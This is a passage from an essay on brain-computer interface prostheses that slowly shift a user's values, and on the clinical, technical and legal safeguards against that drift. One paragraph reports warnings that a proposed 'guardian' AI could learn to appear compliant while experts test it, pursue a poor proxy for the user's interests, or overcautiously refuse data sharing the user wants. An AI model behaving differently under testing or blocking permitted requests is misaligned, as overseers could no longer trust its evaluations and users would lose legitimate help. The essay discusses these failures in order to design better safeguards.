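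Comparing the patient with her original baseline at every step would catch slow drift, but it would also produce false alarms. If doctors tested nine values separately at the usual 5 per cent significance level, there would be about a 37 per cent chance of at least one apparent change even if none of them had changed. After a few false alarms, the doctors and the patient might stop paying attention. The comparison would also flag welcome changes, so it is better to respond to an alarm by examining how the change came about than by reversing it.

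Trials with the device off would work like the on-off comparison that Meier and D'Sa suggested for DBS patients, and would also miss changes the brain had already learned. Doctors could switch minor functions on and off at random without telling the nurse which were on, but she would immediately notice the loss of a major one. If her answers differ with the device on and off, it is also unclear which should have authority. With the device off, she may be closer to her earlier self but unable to follow the arguments that persuaded her.

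Limits set in advance are meant to bind a later self who disagrees with them. Derek Parfit described a young Russian nobleman who expects to inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to revoke it. In middle age he does ask, and she has to decide whether he is the same man she made the promise to.

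Early limits on what engineers add to a prosthesis would be easier to enforce than late instructions to remove something. A clinic can refuse to install a sixth upgrade without touching the patient, but removing a device from a competent adult who objects would mean operating on her by force. These limits would still fail if another clinic was willing to sell her the upgrade, especially if her competitors already had it.

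A veto over individual suggestions would let a user block messages that conflict with her current values, but it would not prevent those values from gradually changing. The nurse could have had a perfect veto for six years and never used it. A veto that turned off the whole device would be even less likely to help, because she would lose much of her ability to think each time she used it.

Outside observers don't share the patient's new values or depend on her device. The 15 moral traits that Strohminger and Nichols used would make a reasonable questionnaire for relatives. But observers have their own values. In experiments published in 2014, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that people tend to see a change as revealing someone's true self when they approve of it. A husband who had liked his wife's deference might report her new independence as damage. It would help to have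 several observers who disagree about politics and religion and aren't paid by the manufacturer.

The later self might refuse all of these checks. She could skip the questionnaires, decline to switch the device off, and stop speaking to the relatives who worried about her. Her refusal might reflect changed values or just irritation at years of paperwork. The simplest remedy would be an agreement before surgery that a refusal pauses further upgrades but leaves the existing device running. Without punishing her for valuing her privacy, that would give her a reason to cooperate until she had all the upgrades she wanted.

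### An AI with a duty of loyalty

A device could also have some of the safeguards built in. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) propose that AI in BCIs should act as a fiduciary, someone legally required to put another person's interests first, such as a lawyer or trustee. They are concerned about large models that are trained on many people's brain recordings and could soon act on a user's behalf within milliseconds. The user can't see how such a model interprets her brain signals, so she can't easily tell whether it is serving her interests.

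The fiduciary AI would have duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. One model would decode the user's signals and propose actions. A separate "guardian" model would check each action or data transfer against written rules and block any that broke them. Experts would train the guardian by rewarding good decisions in simulated cases, and it could also learn from the behaviour of doctors and lawyers. If the system detected a paralysed user's brain preparing to reach for something, it could make the robotic arm more responsive, but it would not move the arm until she consciously intended to reach.

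Besides the guardian, Bhattacharjee and colleagues want independent review boards, legal remedies, and company structures that reduce the pressure to exploit users. They warn that the guardian could fail by learning to appear compliant while experts test it, pursuing a poor substitute for the user's interests, or mishandling a situation it hadn't encountered in training. An overcautious guardian could also refuse to share data that the user had good reason to share. To avoid paternalism, they suggest that the guardian should usually warn the user and let her overrule it, and pause only if she seems confused or under pressure.

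The proposal works best against a company that wants to profit from changing its customers, and much less well against drift that nobody intended. One of its checks would periodically compare the system's interpretation of hidden brain signals with the user's conscious intentions. The nurse's device would pass this check because it does exactly what she now wants. A guardian loyal to the person who wrote the letter would have raised the alarm in the second year, but against the wishes of the woman wearing the device. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not settle which of the two the AI should serve.

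A similar gap affects the AI moral advisers that Erler and Müller discuss. Some philosophers want an adviser that works out what the user's stated values imply, so its designers would have to decide whether to use the values she stated last week or those she stated before her surgery. Others prefer an adviser that questions her, as Socrates might, and leaves the conclusions to her. The questioning kind seems better suited to the nurse, since it could ask when she stopped caring about her patients and what had happened just before. Erler and Müller also suggest certifying advisers, as Norway has begun to do in finance. A certificate could show that an adviser had not favoured its maker in tests, but it couldn't guarantee how the adviser would affect someone over twenty years.

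The duty of confidentiality also conflicts with the use of outside observers. A guardian that noticed a worrying change could help only by telling someone, and the user might have withdrawn her permission by then. Before surgery, she could authorise disclosure to a particular doctor, but this would work only if the law let her make that permission difficult to revoke.

### What the law protects

Chile was the first country to mention brain activity in its constitution. Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024) records that five senators proposed the change in October 2020 to protect mental integrity as neurotechnology advanced. The final text, published in the official gazette as *Ley N° 21.383* (Diario Oficial, 2021), requires scientific and technological development to serve people and to respect life and physical and mental integrity. Legislators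 must regulate how technology may be used on people, with special protection for brain activity and information from it.

The paragraph doesn't mention identity or values, and it leaves the detailed rules to later laws. Its best-known use so far was a privacy case in August 2023, when Chile's Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data its headset had collected from Guido Girardi, one of the five senators.

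UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. According to a brochure by three national commissions for UNESCO, it asks governments to protect people from manipulation, especially by devices that exploit the dopamine reward system (paragraphs 132 and 138). It also asks them to address nudging and closed-loop environments (140), make sure neurotechnology is not used to enforce conformity (75), and keep their rules on enhancement from worsening inequality or compromising human dignity (156).

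*UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, a summary by the law firm Covington in Inside Privacy, adds two points about augmentation. States should prohibit any direct or indirect pressure to use enhancements. This would help people who would otherwise have to give up their values to keep a job. States should also prohibit enhancements that undermine a person's identity. If this second prohibition covered every large change in values, it would forbid the self-creation that DeGrazia defends, so legislators would need something like the tests above to apply it. UNESCO's recommendation is not legally binding, but governments may use it as a starting point for binding laws.

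The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already gives everyone a right to respect for their mental integrity. The EU's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Its preamble says that machine-brain interfaces could make such techniques easier to use.

Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno came closer to protecting values themselves in 2017, when they proposed a human right to psychological continuity. It would bar others from altering a person's identity without that person's consent. The hospice nurse would probably have no claim under any of these rules, because she consented to the device, no one set out to manipulate her, and she would tell the court that she had not been harmed.
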